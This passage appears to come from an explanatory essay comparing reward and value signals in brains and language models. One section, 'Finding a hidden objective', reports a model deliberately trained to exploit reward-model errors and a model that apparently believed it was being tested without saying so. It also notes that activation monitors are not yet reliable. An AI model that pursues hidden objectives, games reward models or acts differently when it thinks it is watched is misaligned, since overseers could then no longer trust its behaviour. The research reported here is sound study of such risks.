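A simple bias toward one letter would have the same effect. Suppose that the letter A adds 1 to the quantity inside Φ. When the outcomes are equally good, the model answers "A" 84 percent of the time, whichever outcome has that label. When one outcome is better by 3, the model still chooses it 98 percent of the time even if it is labeled B. The bias mainly affects close choices, and averaging over both orders removes most of it. Internal activity could help to distinguish such a bias from an expression of indifference, much as OFC recordings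 helped to show where the monkeys' bias toward the second juice arose.

#### From answers to actions

A language model faces no consequences for answering "A" or "B", so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models had consistent preferences, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

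*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, however, reports a gap between the models' fitted utilities and their behavior when the same outcomes served as incentives. An inferred utility can therefore predict one kind of choice almost perfectly but poorly predict what the model will work for. A probe trained on those utilities would have the same limitation.

### Prediction errors in a language model

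Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model a simplified two-step task as text. It chose left or right to reach an "apple" or "orange" state, then chose left or right again and received a reward. Its weights did not change during the task, so it could learn only from the earlier choices and rewards in the text.

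The model did better than chance and often found the best strategy. Q-learning, which takes later rewards into account, fitted its choices better than a version based only on immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated past choices.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and compared its features with the prediction errors from the fitted Q-learning model. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Its activation also jumped when the rewards or the effects of actions changed unexpectedly. A correlation of this size is weak evidence by itself, because a feature that responds only to reward also correlates with prediction errors, as Wilson and Niv showed for the BOLD signal.

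The interventions are more informative. Setting this single feature to zero made the model earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing a different feature from the same layer, the one least related to prediction errors, did not make the model's choices fit Q-learning any worse. Clamping the prediction-error feature at −10 also weakened later signals for value and prediction error.

Demircan and colleagues predicted that the intervention would do harm, but not how much. They could make a stronger prediction by measuring how far the feature rises when the prediction error is, say, 0.5, and then artificially raising the feature by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the action just taken should rise by 0.1. If the two actions had equal values before and the noise level τ was 0.1, the model should now choose that action 73 percent of the time rather than 50 percent.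 General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce exactly this change.

#### Whose reward, and is it a reward?

In another experiment, the language model read the moves of simple Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted what they would do next. It predicted better when the text gave the true rewards than when the rewards were random. Some of the model's features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' prediction errors. Setting four of these features to zero made the model's predictions much worse, while removing unrelated features had little effect.

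These values belonged to the agents the model was observing. A language model learns from text by and about people with many goals, so it may represent what someone finds rewarding without tending to pursue it. A researcher who finds a value signal in a language model must therefore show that it affects the model's own choices, as Demircan and colleagues did in the two-step task.

A third experiment had no rewards. The model read a sequence of words generated by a random walk through three clusters of connected points. One rule for learning such a sequence uses errors in predicting which points will come up later. Features in the model correlated with these errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for simple surprise at the next word. Removing the best feature lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. Prediction errors in a language model can therefore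 concern something other than reward, as dopamine release did when Costa and colleagues' rats learned that one neutral cue followed another.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value signals in models that solve math problems. They set the reward at 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will go on to get the right answer. They trained a probe to predict this value from the activations in a layer, then removed some of its inputs. The probe predicted value about as well with fewer than 1 percent of the activations, and they called the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

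Next they set 1 percent of one layer's activations to zero and tested the model on math problems. The table gives the average accuracy for four early layers.

| Activations set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Those most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Those with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Those a standard pruning method rates as most important | 65.8% |

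The comparison groups rule out the possibility that removing any 1 percent of neurons would have this effect. Removing value neurons from one layer also hardly affected the recall of facts, so the damage did not disable the model entirely. But reasoning takes many more steps than recall, so a small chance of error at each step could harm it more. If each step still had a 99 percent chance of being right, a one-step answer would hardly be affected, but a 100-step solution would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues add that the selected neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

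Their own results suggest another possible explanation, which is that value neurons may partly encode how hard a question looks. Before a model had written anything, its value neurons predicted whether it would succeed with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Question length scored 0.62, and it predicted success better than value neurons did for one of the four models tested.

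Xu and colleagues also looked for *dopamine neurons*, which follow changes in the probability of success. They estimated this probability by having the model finish each partial solution many times. If a paragraph raises it from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of activations again predicted these errors about as well as the whole layer did, but the researchers trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3.

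They then had three models write four candidates for each next step and used the probe to pick the best. The models solved 72 percent of problems this way, compared with 66 percent with random choices and 64 percent when the researchers picked the candidate with the highest average log probability. The mouse study lacked a similar test, one comparing a reward signal with the log frequency of actions. But the comparison with log probability is uneven, because the probe was trained on examples of successful and unsuccessful steps, and log probability uses no such information.

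Both kinds of neuron could belong to a system that estimates how likely an answer is to be right without influencing what the model tries to do. One could test this by offering the model a choice between two tasks, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did, and artificially raising the value signal for one of them. If the signal influences the model's choices, the model should pick that task more often.

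### Tests in which researchers know the answer

Researchers can train an artificial network to have a known reward function, then check whether a method recovers it. They can't check this directly in an animal, because nobody knows its true reward function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained a language model to have one of two levels of risk aversion, then recovered both levels accurately from its choices among new options. This shows that the method can recover a preference from choices, but not that the model computes a utility.

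Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, inferred the reward from activity instead. They simulated a network of eight neurons with an input that was either −1 or 1. The network earned a reward of 1 if exactly two neurons fired when the input was −1, or exactly six when it was 1, and 0 otherwise. They treated each neuron as an agent whose action is to fire or stay silent, and adjusted the neurons to earn as much reward as possible while limiting how much information each one used. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), applied to the activity alone, then recovered the reward rule, which is hard to guess from watching the neurons.

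For a network without input, the inferred reward has a simple formula:

r = nλ Σ log[p(neuron's state | states of the others)/p(neuron's state)] + constant

where n is the number of neurons, λ is the cost of using information, and the sum runs over the neurons. As in the derivation for mouse behavior, the reward restates how often things happen. The solution is unique partly because Chalk and colleagues let the reward depend only on the present state, which excludes most potential shaping. The inferred reward is useful because it predicts how the neurons should respond after one of them dies or the input changes. In the simulation those predictions became accurate with enough data, but the researchers had built the network to satisfy the method's assumptions. A real circuit might not be maximizing anything.

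#### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including exploiting their errors. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. They examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, but they also ran behavioral tests and searched the training data, so their success does not show that examining the internal activity alone was enough.

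A newer tool makes such searches easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

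A description can help reconstruct the activations without being true, since training does not directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings with other methods. In one of these findings, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. If a model similarly hides its objective, a utility function fitted to its choices during tests could describe only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched.

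### How AI models differ from brains

Developers know the reward used in training, but the trained model may not represent it. Demircan and colleagues found prediction-error features in a model that had learned to predict text and had not been rewarded for solving the tasks they studied. However, researchers can change a model's training and test the effect on its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the preferences of simulated citizens, and its agreement with those preferences on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. If the model's activations represent utility, the values decoded from them should have shifted in the same direction, even with a probe trained before the change.

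Access to every unit also leads to more false matches. Llama 3 70B has 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 activations for each token. If researchers tested each one against a value signal at p < 0.001, about 655 would pass by chance. They need to choose features on one set of data and test them on another, and to write down the rival explanations and the size of each intervention beforehand.

Decades of anatomy and experiments in animals give researchers a reason to look at dopamine neurons before they see any new data. Researchers can't assume that a language model has an evolved reward circuit. Even if they call some of its activations "dopamine neurons," they need evidence from the model itself that those activations are linked to reward.

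Companies are nevertheless starting to rely on internal activity to detect unwanted behavior. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to working on tools that help with safety soon. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic's products already include monitors that read activations, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

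### Using brain signals to train a reward

Brain signals can also help create a reward for a machine. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. Sudden changes on the road produced a brief brain response, and its strength was related to how quickly the driver reacted.

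The researchers trained a network to predict the strength of this response from images of the road and added the prediction to the reward of a program learning to drive. The program became better at avoiding collisions. Once the network had been trained, a car could use the method without anyone's EEG being recorded.

This success does not show that the brain response represents reward. A response to a sudden event may reflect surprise, attention or preparation to brake, and any signal that marks dangerous moments could help a program learn to avoid them. Researchers could test this by replacing the predicted brain response with a simple measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision. Drivers' EEG also can't independently check a reward inferred from the program's driving, because any match would be partly due to training the program on predicted brain responses.
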